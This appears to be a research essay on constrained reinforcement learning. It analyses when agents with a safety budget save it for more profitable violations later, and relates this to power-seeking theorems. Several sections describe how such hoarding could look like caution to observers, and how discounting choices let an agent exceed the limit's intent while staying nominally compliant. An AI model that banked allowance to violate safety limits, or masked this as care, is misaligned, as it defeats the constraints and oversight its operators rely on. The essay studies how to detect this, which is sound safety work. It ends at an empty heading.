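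If spare budget is worthless to an agent, it may have no reason to avoid wasting it. When the robot has 10 seconds left and no useful crossing ahead, idling in the aisle for a moment might not change its reward. Carrara and colleagues rule out this waste by defining an optimal policy as one with the lowest expected cost among those that earn the highest reward possible within the budget. This tie-break prevents pointless violations, but it doesn't discourage saving for profitable ones. If saving 5 seconds now lets the robot earn more later, the plan that saves them earns a higher reward than the plan that doesn't, so the tie-break doesn't apply.

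Extra budget is worth most when it lets the agent commit a very high-reward violation without exceeding its limit. It can also be worth a lot when the agent is close to the minimal budget that Castellano and colleagues compute, which is the smallest balance with which it can be certain of avoiding an overrun. Suppose every route to a station could accidentally use up 2 seconds of the robot's budget. Raising its balance from 1 second to 2 then makes the delivery possible. An agent that protects those 2 seconds is keeping a safety buffer and may not intend to commit a violation later, so a high marginal value doesn't show that it is hoarding.

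### A stock and a price

The Lagrangian method also puts a value on budget, through its multiplier $\lambda$. Let $J^*(d)$ be the best expected reward under an expected-cost limit $d$. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to search knowledge graphs under limits on graph edges, response time and text length, states the standard relationship:

$$\frac{\partial J^*(d)}{\partial d} = \lambda^*$$

At the optimum, the multiplier equals the marginal value of the budget at the start of the episode. Much of the justification comes from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), which proves that $J^*$ is concave, because for any two policies there is a third whose expected reward and cost are a weighted average of theirs. The paper uses this to show that solving for the best multiplier gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem,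 provided that rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within the limits.

If the two later crossings may take at most 7 seconds in total on average, an extra second is worth 0.5, so $\lambda^* = 0.5$. At this value, the robot always makes the 4-second crossing and is indifferent about the 6-second one. If it makes the 6-second crossing half the time, it uses exactly 7 seconds on average.

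After training, however, a memoryless agent with a fixed multiplier faces the same penalty for a violation whatever it has done before. If the next state is the same either way, it commits the violation when $g > \lambda c$. Holding back avoids the penalty of $\lambda c$ but doesn't reduce the penalty for later violations, so it gives the agent nothing to save for later.

A fixed penalty also doesn't limit the total cost the agent can incur. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, points out that under such a penalty, high-reward behavior can remain favored even when its cost exceeds the budget. If a round offers twenty crossings whose reward exceeds the penalty, instead of two, the robot will make all twenty.

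In some problems, no fixed multipliers (the weights on the constraints) lead to the right behavior. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. If one region has a higher weight, the agent never needs to visit the other, and even if the weights are equal, it may still ignore one region without losing any weighted reward. The paper adds the multipliers to the state and keeps updating them from past results, so a neglected region becomes steadily more attractive.

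This method provably meets the requirements in the long run with probability one, and its average reward is close to the optimum if the updates are small. The changing multipliers act somewhat like a running record of past costs, but the agent still doesn't learn to hold back now to keep later multipliers lower.

An agent has even less to save under a hard mask, which blocks forbidden actions outright. If the robot may never enter the aisle, staying out this morning doesn't let it in this afternoon. This changes if the mask depends on the remaining budget, as it does in Brahmanage and Kumar's method. A larger budget then allows every action that a smaller one does, and sometimes more. The agent can therefore gain by saving budget if this makes more actions available later, even if it can never choose a forbidden one.

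### Agents that cannot see their balance

A policy that can't observe its balance may still spend the budget well. Suppose the corridor sometimes gets blocked in the eighth minute and the robot can observe the time. Training could produce a policy that never dashes through the aisle in the first minute but does in the eighth if the corridor is blocked. The policy allocates the budget sensibly because it was trained by comparing the results of whole rounds. The balance is valuable to this agent, but the agent can't respond to changes in it. If a detour around a spill unexpectedly uses 3 seconds of aisle time in the fourth minute, the policy will still dash in the eighth and exceed the budget.

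An agent with memory can do better if it can observe its costs and knows the initial budget, because it can then track how much remains. Designers can also show the agent its remaining budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for language-model agents by including the initial and remaining budgets in the text they observe. These budgets limit steps, tool calls or text length instead of safety costs, but the mechanism would be the same. Each training episode in the paper also starts with a randomly drawn budget, so the agent can't rely on a fixed spending schedule.

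A researcher could test whether an agent uses its remaining budget to make decisions by changing only the displayed amount. If the agent's choices stay the same in situations where the amount should matter, it isn't treating the budget as a resource, even if its spending looks sensible.

### Does this mean agents will tend to save budget?

Researchers have long argued that many different goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and keep its options open. Applied to a safety budget, the argument goes roughly as follows:

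1. In any given state, an agent with more remaining budget has all the options it would have with less, and possibly others.
2. For most goals, having more options is useful.
3. Capable agents do what is useful for their goals.
4. Capable agents will therefore tend to preserve their budget, whatever their goals are.

The first premise follows from the proof above. A theorem in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) supports the second and fits budgets closely. It concerns an agent that maximizes expected utility but whose goals are unknown. The agent's utility function is random, with no outcome favored in advance, no utility function ruled out, and almost no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally. If one situation offers every possibility that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the first.

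Anything the agent wants from the smaller set is also in the larger one, so it never has a reason to prefer the smaller. For some utility functions, the best option is only in the larger set. For the rest, the two sets are equally good, and the agent picks between them at random.

Tarsney also proves a stronger result for resources that let the agent do better at any goal, possibly including money, energy and computing power. The agent is almost certain to choose the larger set of such resources. A safety budget is usually less versatile because it only helps with actions that have a safety cost, so a robot whose only goal is to stay in the depot gains nothing from aisle time.

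The main difficulty is that these theorems compare having more budget with having less in otherwise identical situations, whereas the robot must choose between crossing the aisle now and keeping the budget. If it crosses, it may reach a station before a shipment leaves, which would give it options it would lose by waiting. Neither the options from crossing nor those from waiting include all of the other set. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve tradeoffs like this, and proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

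The proof compares two situations, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and each of the others then has probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome of its choice to probability 1/2, and each of the others then has probability 1/6. An agent that wants only to avoid one bad outcome prefers the first situation. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, because it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which situation offers more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goal. Whether it is more useful to keep budget or to reach a station early can depend on the goal in the same way.

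Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work directly with Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as the average optimal value the agent can reach from it across many reward functions $R$, leaving out the reward for the current state:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

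"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares two actions, going left and going right. Suppose the possible futures after going right include a copy of all those after going left, with the states relabeled. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that makes going right better. Subject to some conditions on which states the agent can reach, going right is therefore optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. One of the paper's examples is a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase permanently removes options, so optimal policies tend not to do it immediately. Spending budget is similarly irreversible within an episode.

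This result is difficult to apply to budgets. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy, and a violation that changes the robot's position as well as its remaining budget may break them. The budget-augmented problem also treats the same location with 10 seconds left and with 4 seconds left as two separate states, so some rearrangements reward the robot for running its budget down. Designers normally use rewards that don't depend on the remaining budget, so a majority across all rearrangements is weak evidence about the rewards they would choose.

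For ordinary rewards, extra budget never hurts, but under the spending rule, saving it is optimal only when its future value is at least as great as the gain from spending it now. A robot acting optimally may spend its whole budget in the first minute if it has many small opportunities and no large ones ahead.

The third premise is also uncertain. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent trained to value more than its task reward might likewise decline to save budget for a violation that would increase that reward.

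Trained agents may also fail to optimize their reward. The theorems from Turner and colleagues cover only optimal policies in finite problems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends them to many other decision-making procedures that designers can redirect towards different goals by changing their parameters. This weakens the objection about optimality, but the extended results still describe tendencies across many possible parameter settings and can't show what a particular trained network has learned. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Turner's argument that reward is not what trained policies optimize, and takes it as a general warning against inferring their behavior from theorems about optimal policies.

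Training can also make an agent value a resource too much. Thorstad discusses an agent that Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that large language models would make this mistake, since they can explain why it is one, as GPT-4o did when he asked. But a correct explanation is weak evidence about what a model would do after extensive training on a task where saving the resource usually helped.

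The two kinds of saving should look different at the end of an episode. Unspent budget has no further use on the last step, so an agent that saves only for later reward should commit any violation that increases its reward and fits within the remaining budget. An agent that has learned to value the budget itself might still avoid such violations.

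## When it pays to save the budget for later

The delivery robot starts a round with a budget of ten seconds in the aisle. It reaches the aisle in the first minute but takes the corridor instead. It may be *hoarding*, which means passing up a violation that would increase its reward now because the saved budget should allow a more valuable one later. It could also be avoiding the aisle for other reasons, which would lead to different behavior in the eighth minute.

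### Hoarding and its look-alikes

The robot might be keeping a *safety buffer*. Spills sometimes force it into the aisle, and if it has already used its ten seconds, the next forced entry will put it over budget. Or the dash might gain nothing, perhaps because the next station isn't ready for the part, so the robot has allowance left over that it has no plan to use. The robot could also just be cautious, having learned to stay out of the aisle whatever its balance. A memoryless Lagrangian agent with a fixed multiplier also ignores its balance, but it avoids only the violations that earn less than the penalty.

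Changing only the balance that the robot observes helps narrow down why it leaves seconds unspent. A robot that is hoarding seconds or keeping a buffer should react, since it has a use for extra seconds. A robot that is ordinarily cautious, or that has nothing worth using them for, should behave the same whatever the balance.

To distinguish hoarding from keeping a buffer, a researcher has to hold the remaining budget fixed and change what the robot will face later. Suppose the robot can observe that no later crossing will save time, but spills are as likely as before. A hoarding robot should then dash because it has no reason to save its budget, while a robot that was keeping a buffer still needs it. If spills become impossible but later crossings can still save time, the robot with the buffer should dash and the hoarding robot should wait.

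| Reason for refusing | Larger balance | No profitable violations ahead | No accidents ahead | Higher reward for violating now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoarding | usually more willing | accepts | still refuses | accepts above some threshold |
| Safety buffer | more willing | still refuses | accepts | still refuses if the limit is strict |
| Nothing worth buying | no change | no change | no change | accepts as soon as it pays |
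| Ordinary caution | no change | no change | no change | refuses, or accepts above a fixed price |

These comparisons work only if the robot can observe the change and has trained on both kinds of rounds. Otherwise it may keep behaving as before out of habit, and an observer would mistake hoarding for caution.

The amount an agent saves also helps show whether it is saving only as a buffer against accidents. Under an almost-sure constraint, the buffer never needs to be larger than the minimal budget that Castellano and colleagues compute. If accidents can use at most 2 seconds and the robot won't spend any of its 10, a buffer explains only 2 of the seconds it saves. This is weaker evidence than removing the accidents, because a trained agent may overestimate the risk and save more than it needs.

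Budget left at the end of an episode is usually evidence against hoarding. Sootla and colleagues give an example of a different kind of saving. When they removed the remaining budget from the state of an agent that balances a double pendulum, its safety costs fell well below the limit and its task performance got much worse. They suggest that the policy was hedging, which makes sense for an agent that has to stay within a limit without knowing how much budget it has left.

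### Ten steps and one violation

A ten-step model shows when saving the budget is optimal. At each step the agent can commit one violation, which uses one unit of budget. The violation's reward $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent observes $x$ before deciding. If it refuses, it earns nothing at that step and can't take that violation later. The budget is one unit for the whole episode, and the constraint must hold almost surely. Violations never happen by accident, so the agent doesn't need a buffer.

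Mathematicians call this Moser's problem, after a 1956 paper. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) traces its history to Arthur Cayley, who posed a similar question about drawing lottery tickets from an urn.

Let $V(n)$ be the expected reward under the best policy with $n$ steps left and the unit unspent. If the agent accepts the current violation, it gets $x$ and nothing afterwards. If it refuses, its expected reward is $V(n-1)$. It should therefore accept only if $x$ exceeds the threshold $V(n-1)$, which is the value of waiting.

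Write $v$ for $V(n-1)$. The agent refuses with probability $v$ and then expects $v$. It accepts with probability $1-v$, and the rewards it accepts average $(1+v)/2$. Adding these up gives

$$V(n) = v \cdot v + (1-v)\,\frac{1+v}{2} = \frac{1 + V(n-1)^2}{2}, \qquad V(0) = 0$$

The first three values are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.695. The ninth is 0.850 and the tenth is 0.861. Nine steps remain after the first, so on the first step the agent refuses any violation worth less than 0.850.

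| Step | Accept if the reward exceeds | Chance the unit is still unspent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.850 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.836 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.820 | 71.1% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 58.3% |
| 5 | 0.775 | 46.7% |
| 6 | 0.742 | 36.2% |
| 7 | 0.695 | 26.8% |
| 8 | 0.625 | 18.7% |
| 9 | 0.500 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 5.8% |

The last column uses a formula from *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (Demers, 2018), which studies how long such searches last. With rewards uniform on $[0,1]$, the chance of refusing at a step equals the threshold, so the chance of reaching a step with the unit unspent is the product of all earlier thresholds. The product of the first nine is 0.058, so in 5.8 percent of episodes the agent turns down nine violations in a row, some perhaps worth 0.8 or more, and then accepts whatever the tenth step offers.

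So this agent saves its unit early in an episode but always spends it by the end, at step 4.6 on average. In long episodes, it spends the unit about a third of the way through on average, and Gnedin shows that the chance of the unit lasting beyond a fraction $t$ of the episode approaches $(1-t)^2$. With a hundred steps, the agent still has the unit at the last step in only about 0.1 percent of episodes.

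An agent that took the first violation it met would earn 0.5 on average. One that could see all ten rewards in advance would take the largest and earn $10/11$, or 0.909, on average. An agent that hoards its budget earns 0.861 without seeing the rewards in advance, which is most of the possible gain. If the more rewarding violations are also more harmful, the hoarding agent commits a more harmful violation than an agent that doesn't wait. If the unit of budget had to last for many such episodes, the hoarding agent would hold out for an even higher reward.

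The best policy in the same model is different under an expected-cost constraint. If the agent may commit one violation per episode on average, the best policy is to accept any violation worth more than 0.9 at every step, since a tenth of violations are worth that much. This policy earns 0.95 per episode. About 35 percent of its episodes contain no violation, and 26 percent contain more than one. Because the threshold is constant, the agent turns down a reward of 0.85 on the last step even if it has committed no violations in that episode, whereas the hoarding agent would accept a reward of 0.01.

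The calculation also assumes that the agent knows how rewards are distributed, which is reasonable after training on many similar episodes. In an unfamiliar task, it might only be able to tell whether a violation is the best so far. Demers describes Bearden's result for this case. With $N$ steps, the agent should refuse roughly the first $\sqrt{N} - 1$ violations whatever their reward, then accept the next one better than all before it, or the last one if none is. With ten steps, it refuses the first two and earns 0.733 on average. An agent that doesn't know the distribution therefore still has a reason to wait, and can even refuse an early violation worth 0.99 that the informed agent would accept.

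### More than one unit

With a larger budget, the agent can accept a violation and still have something left. Let $V(n,b)$ be the expected reward with $n$ steps and $b$ units left. Accepting leads to $x + V(n-1,b-1)$ and refusing leads to $V(n-1,b)$, so the threshold is

$$\Delta = V(n-1,b) - V(n-1,b-1)$$

This is the marginal value of the unit the agent would spend. An agent that always refused the current violation would earn $V(n-1,b)$. The choice to accept adds the average amount by which $x$ exceeds $\Delta$, counting zero when it doesn't:

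$$V(n,b) = V(n-1,b) + \int_{\Delta}^{1}(x - \Delta)\,dx = V(n-1,b) + \frac{(1-\Delta)^2}{2}$$

The starting values are $V(0,b) = 0$ and $V(n,0) = 0$. With $b=1$, this reduces to the earlier recursion. *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* (Bray, 2019) uses an equivalent equation for an employer who interviews $n$ candidates for $k$ positions and must decide on each one immediately.

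With $b = 2$ and three steps left, the agent compares $V(2,2) = 1$ with $V(2,1) = 0.625$. The threshold is the difference, 0.375, and $V(3,2) = 1 + 0.625^2/2 = 1.195$. Repeating this calculation for up to ten steps gives the following values.

| Steps left, $n$ | $V(n,1)$ | $V(n,2)$ | Threshold with two units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 1.195 | 0.375 |
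| 4 | 0.742 | 1.320 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 1.409 | 0.579 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 1.476 | 0.634 |
| 7 | 0.820 | 1.529 | 0.676 |
| 8 | 0.836 | 1.571 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.850 | 1.606 | 0.735 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 1.636 | 0.757 |

At the start of a ten-step episode, the first unit of budget is worth 0.861 and the second adds 0.775. Suppose an agent can gain 0.80 by violating the constraint at step 1. An agent with two units accepts because its threshold is 0.757, while an agent with one unit refuses. The agent that accepted then has one unit left and needs at least 0.836 at step 2, so it would refuse another offer of 0.80.

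### What holds for threshold policies in general

Operations researchers study a broader version of this choice as the *dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem*. As Kleywegt and Papastavrou (1998) define it, items arrive at random times, and the decision maker learns each item's size and reward on arrival, then accepts or rejects it. The space left in the knapsack corresponds to the remaining budget, an item's size to the cost of a violation, and its reward to the reward for that violation. *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Deadlines* sets a fixed time limit, like the end of an episode. The best policy is again to compare each reward with a threshold. *Dynamic and stochastic models with freight distribution applications* proves that such a policy is optimal for problems such as a transport manager's choice of which loads to carry.

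If all violations cost the same, the thresholds move in predictable ways. Lu (2018), in *Heuristic Policies for Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Time-Varying Random Demand*, proves several properties of the value function that determine how:

- **More budget lowers the threshold.** Each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. Bray makes the same point about the employer, who won't become pickier with more positions to fill.
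- **Less time lowers the threshold, if the balance stays the same.** Each step that passes takes one opportunity with it.
- **Spending a unit doesn't lower the next threshold.** The loss of a unit matters at least as much as the loss of a step, which is why the agent above went from 0.757 to 0.836. (Lu's verbal explanation of this inequality has the direction reversed, but the inequality itself agrees with the table.)

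These properties still hold if the distribution of rewards changes during the episode in a way the agent knows. If the best opportunities come near the end, the threshold stays high for longer, but at a fixed balance it never rises from one step to the next.

*The Stochastic Knapsack Revisited* (Lin, Lu and Yao, 2007) uses this structure to design simpler policies for a company that sells computers returned from leases. The company begins by accepting only the highest price and adds lower prices at times fixed in advance, regardless of how much stock remains, until the stock runs out. This is worse than the optimal policy, but the relative loss goes to zero as the stock and the selling period grow together.

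This makes hoarding harder to detect. With a large budget, an agent can do nearly as well by basing its decisions on the time remaining as on the budget remaining. It will refuse modest violations early and accept them late, as a budget-aware agent would, even if it reacts to its budget only when nothing is left. The falling threshold is therefore good evidence that the agent saves, but poor evidence that it tracks its remaining budget.

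### Violations that cost different amounts

Lu's first property fails when costs vary, as it did when the robot did best to wait with 10 seconds left but cross with 9. Lu finds the same irregularity in a small knapsack example with two prices and order sizes from one to four. Each extra unit of budget no longer always adds less value than the one before, so the threshold can rise as well as fall as the balance grows. A researcher who tests an agent at only two balances could easily get a result in the unexpected direction and conclude that the agent isn't saving.

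When costs vary, an agent may also save in order to buy something cheaper. Arlotto and Xie (2018), in *Logarithmic Regret in the Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Equal Rewards*, study items that all earn the same but have different weights. Their policy accepts an item only if its weight is below a threshold, which it recalculates at every step so that the expected use of capacity is an equal share of what remains. Suppose costs are uniform on $[0,1]$, the balance is 1 and ten steps are left. The equal share is 0.1 per step, and the threshold $\epsilon$ solves

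$$\int_0^{\epsilon} w\,dw = \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} = 0.1$$

so $\epsilon = 0.447$. The agent turns down a violation that costs 0.6 even though it fits within the budget, because the same allowance will probably pay for two or more cheaper ones.

Arlotto and Xie prove that, for a wide class of weight distributions, this policy falls short of what perfect foresight would achieve by an amount that grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps. An agent that followed it would avoid the violations with the highest measured cost so that it could commit more violations in total. This avoidance would make the agent look careful.

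All these models assume that accepting an item doesn't change which items arrive next. A dash through the aisle changes the robot's later opportunities, so none of the three properties is guaranteed in its case.

### When waiting gains nothing

Suppose every violation in the ten-step model earns 0.5. Then $V(n)$ is 0.5 for any $n$ from one to ten, so the agent is indifferent to when it spends the unit, as long as it does so before the episode ends. We would therefore learn little from whether a trained agent waits in this situation.

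The rewards have to be nearly identical for this to happen, though. If they are uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, the thresholds move closer together but keep their relative positions within the range. The first threshold is 0.535, so the agent still refuses 85 percent of first offers. The benefit is much smaller, however, because hoarding earns 0.536 on average, compared with 0.5 for taking the first violation. An optimal agent would hoard just as strictly for this small gain, but a learning algorithm with noisy rewards might never discover it.

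A larger budget gradually weakens the motive to save. Bray proves that the chance of accepting the first violation with $k$ units and the chance with $n-k$ units add up to one, because choosing which $k$ violations to accept is the same problem as choosing which $n-k$ to refuse. In the ten-step problem, the first threshold is therefore 0.850 with one unit and 0.150 with nine, 0.757 with two and 0.243 with eight, and exactly 0.5 with five. The agent has a reason to refuse some violations unless it has ten units, one for every step.

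The motive to save also disappears on the last step, and it weakens when the agent doesn't know which step will be the last. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) covers a version of Moser's problem with a random number of steps. As a simple case, suppose each step has a 10 percent chance of being the last and the episode never runs beyond ten steps. The value of waiting is then $0.9\,V(n-1)$, and the first threshold drops from 0.850 to 0.625. An agent that might be shut down or reassigned at any moment has less reason to save, if it has learned about that risk in training.

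Worsening opportunities have a similar effect. Demers considers offers whose upper limit declines steadily, from $N$ at the first step to 1 at the last. With ten steps, the first offer is uniform between 0 and 10, and the agent should accept it if it exceeds 6.05, which happens 40 percent of the time. If the limit stayed constant, the agent would accept the first offer 15 percent of the time. The difference grows with episode length. With a million offers, the average search lasts about 707 steps if the limit declines and about 333,000 if it doesn't.

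### Allowance that grows while it waits

The agents above save budget because some opportunities are better than others. The way a designer discounts cost can also give an agent a reason to save, even if every violation is the same.

In Sauté RL, unspent budget grows by a factor of $1/\gamma_c$ at each step, where $\gamma_c$ is the safety discount. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, one unit becomes

$$0.99^{-100} = 2.73$$

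after 100 steps. The constraint limits the discounted sum of costs, so an act that costs one unit at step 100 uses only 0.37 of a unit of the original budget.

Whether the agent should wait also depends on how quickly its reward loses value. Suppose each violation earns $g$ and costs $c$. At step $t$, the reward is worth $\gamma^t g$ from the agent's starting point, and the violation uses $\gamma_c^t c$ of the original budget. The reward per unit of original budget is

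$$\frac{\gamma^t g}{\gamma_c^t c} = \frac{g}{c}\left(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_c}\right)^t$$

The fraction $\gamma/\gamma_c$ settles the matter.

| Reward discount $\gamma$ | Safety discount $\gamma_c$ | Value after 100 steps of a unit worth 1 now | Best timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.73 | late |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | no preference |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.37 | early |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no preference |

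If the designer discounts cost faster than reward, the agent does better to save its budget for later. If the two rates match, the growth in budget cancels the loss in reward. If the designer discounts only reward, the agent does better to spend early.

The calculation treats budget as divisible. If each violation uses a whole unit, growth helps only once the budget covers an additional violation. With a safety discount of 0.99, a starting budget of one unit takes 69 steps to reach two. In the ten-step model it would reach only 1.09 units by the last step, so the thresholds would stay the same.

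Over longer episodes, the effect can defeat the purpose of the limit. Suppose the delivery robot has a 600-second round and a budget of 10, and its engineers set $\gamma_c = 0.99$ but don't discount reward. If the robot enters the aisle immediately, it can stay for 10 seconds. If it stays out for the first 227 seconds, it can spend the remaining 373 in the aisle, because the discounted cost of those seconds is 9.97. The robot then stays within its discounted budget despite being among the forklift drivers for more than six minutes.

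When opportunities also differ in value, both motives enter the same rule. From a balance of $z$, refusing a violation leads to $z/\gamma_c$ and accepting it leads to $(z-c)/\gamma_c$. The agent should therefore accept only if the immediate gain satisfies

$$g > \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V\!\left(s', \frac{z}{\gamma_c}\right) - V\!\left(s', \frac{z-c}{\gamma_c}\right)\right]$$

assuming that both choices lead to the same next state $s'$. With $\gamma_c = 1$, this is the earlier spending rule. To find out which motive is at work, a researcher could make all the violations equally rewarding. An agent that still consistently waits is responding to the growth of its allowance, or learned to wait in training where that paid. Retraining it with $\gamma_c = 1$ would separate these two.

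Mismatched discounts also affect agents that don't track their remaining budget. Under the Lagrangian method with multiplier $\lambda$, the effective penalty per unit of cost at step $t$, relative to reward at the same step, is $\lambda(\gamma_c/\gamma)^t$. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.9 falls to 0.33 after 100 steps. An agent that can observe the time will avoid violations early that it would accept later. Early restraint gains the agent nothing, even though it resembles saving, because the penalty falls at the same rate whatever the agent does.

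Mathematicians have studied problems that mix discount factors since the 1980s. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz survey problems in which parts of the objective have different discount factors, and show that the best policy may need to depend on time as well as state. When the objective combines discounted costs with a long-run average, some nearly optimal policies optimize only the average after some point, because the remaining discounted costs are negligible by then. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) extends the analysis to problems with constraints, and *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for problems where the objective and the constraint have different discount factors.

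In practice, whether discounting favors saving budget or spending it early depends on default settings that few people would think of as safety decisions. Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount to 1 in all their Sauté experiments, so unspent budget never grew. Their default task discount was 0.99, which gives a mild reason to spend early. In the ten-step model, discounting reward at 0.99 lowers the first threshold from 0.850 to 0.818. The Lagrangian methods they compared against used 0.99 by default for both discounts, so the two effects cancel. If a Sauté agent in these experiments held back budget, there would have to be another reason, such as better opportunities later in the episode or the risk of accidental cost.

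## What trained agents do with their budgets

An optimal agent saves its budget when a better opportunity is likely to come later, but a trained agent may not have learned to do this. No published experiment seems to test directly whether trained agents hoard a safety budget. Most studies report the total cost of each episode but not when the agent incurred it, and many use tasks in which no later opportunity is better than the first. These studies still show how much of the budget agents use and whether the remaining amount affects their choices.

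### How much of the budget agents use

Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté RL on several simulated control tasks. They trained each agent five times from different random starting points and evaluated each trained agent on 100 episodes. The agents used their budgets very differently from task to task.

| Task | Budget | Average cost | Share used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 40 | 38.15 | 95% |
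| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 4.51 | 45% |
| Driving a small robot to a goal near a hazard | 20 | 0.19 | 1% |

The first row describes trained agents with the overrun penalty $n$ set to 1,000. The other two rows come from episodes recorded during training, when the agents were still exploring.

The small robot probably left its budget alone because spending it wouldn't have increased its reward. The robot starts at a random position, incurs cost for every step inside the hazard, and finishes when it reaches the goal. An agent trained without any constraint had an average cost of about 16, but at least a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 52 or more. If driving straight through the hazard incurs a cost of about 52, a budget of 20 doesn't cover it, and the robot does best to go around. The detour reduced its average reward only slightly, to 2.77 from the unconstrained agent's 2.89. The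 arm gave up even less, with a reward within 1 percent of the unconstrained agent's. Neither result is a sign of saving, and the small robot had no second hazard to save its budget for.

The double-pendulum agents used nearly everything, but they had no reason to wait either. The safety cost of a step depends on the angle $\theta$ of the first pole, in degrees from upright:

$$c = 1 - \frac{|\theta - 25|}{50} \quad \text{for } -25 \leq \theta \leq 75$$

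Outside that range the cost is zero. An upright pole therefore incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, so a budget of 40 allows about 80 upright steps in an episode of at most 200. Each step of balancing earns a reward of up to about 1, and its cost is roughly constant throughout the episode. A late step is worth no more than an early one, and slightly less when rewards are discounted at 0.99. An optimal agent wouldn't hoard budget here, so even a full record of when these agents incurred cost couldn't have shown hoarding.

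The same experiment shows how little the total reveals about whether an agent spends well. Sootla and colleagues varied the penalty $n$ and kept the budget at 40. (With $n = 0$, the agent simply earns nothing after an overrun.)

| Penalty $n$ | Average cost | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.56 | 74.87 |
| 10 | 38.38 | 71.68 |
| 100 | 37.71 | 79.29 |
| 1,000 | 38.15 | 83.95 |
| 10,000 | 38.09 | 78.95 |
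| 100,000 | 37.92 | 76.42 |

The agents trained with $n = 10$ used the most budget and earned the least reward. Those trained with $n = 1{,}000$ earned 17 percent more while using almost as much budget. Some agents evidently balanced the pole for longer per unit of budget, perhaps by leaning it slightly away from the angles that use up budget. All six groups used nearly the same share of their budgets, so that measure alone would barely distinguish them.

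### Whether the remaining budget changes behavior

Hoarding requires an agent to respond to its remaining budget, and there is good evidence that Sauté agents do. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80, without further training. The policies had similar costs and rewards to policies trained for 40 and 80, although a few episodes went over budget. Policies trained with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably.

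Only the starting balance changed between these tests, so any change in how much the policies spent must have resulted from the balance they observed. This rules out ordinary caution but little else. An agent that spends freely until its balance is nearly gone, and only then becomes careful, would also adapt to a budget of 40 or 80. To distinguish hoarding from this behavior, we would need to see an agent refuse a profitable violation while it still had enough budget left for one.

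The experiments in which Sootla and colleagues hid the balance also support this conclusion, but only for one task. Double-pendulum agents that couldn't see their balance left much of the budget unused and earned less reward. Hiding the balance made little difference in the simpler task of swinging up a single pendulum. Sootla and colleagues explain that every test episode of that task started from nearly the same position, so the balance at any given moment was also nearly the same across episodes. The pendulum's ordinary state therefore carried most of the information the balance would have added. They warn that this makes the effect of showing the balance easy to overlook.

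Seeing the balance isn't enough to make an agent limit its costs. When Sootla and colleagues kept the balance in the state but removed the penalty for overruns, the agents behaved much like unconstrained ones, because running out had no consequence.

These experiments all used almost-sure constraints. In the Simmer paper, Sootla and colleagues tested the balance under limits on average cost, where in theory the best achievable policy doesn't need it. They trained agents to swing up a pendulum using the Lagrangian version of PPO, with three random seeds and the same settings throughout. Agents that observed their balance almost never exceeded the limit on average cost, while those that didn't had trouble converging. On the task with the small robot and the hazard, they used the damped Lagrangian method from Stooke and colleagues. Over three runs, showing agents their balance made training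 steadier and their behavior safer.

This fits Altman's theorem, because the theorem concerns which policies exist, not how easily an algorithm finds them. Sootla and colleagues suggest that the balance helps because costs are sparse in both tasks. It gives the agent a continuous signal of how close it is to the limit, whereas otherwise the agent finds out that it has overspent only once the episode is over.

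Simmer starts training with a strict budget and raises it towards the target between rounds, either on a fixed schedule or with a controller that lowers it again when costs get too high. On standard Safety Gym tasks, for example, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The method generally reduced overruns during training without much effect on reward. The results are plotted over the course of training with only a single total for each episode, so they can't show whether an agent holds budget back early in an episode.

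### Agents that pay for each action

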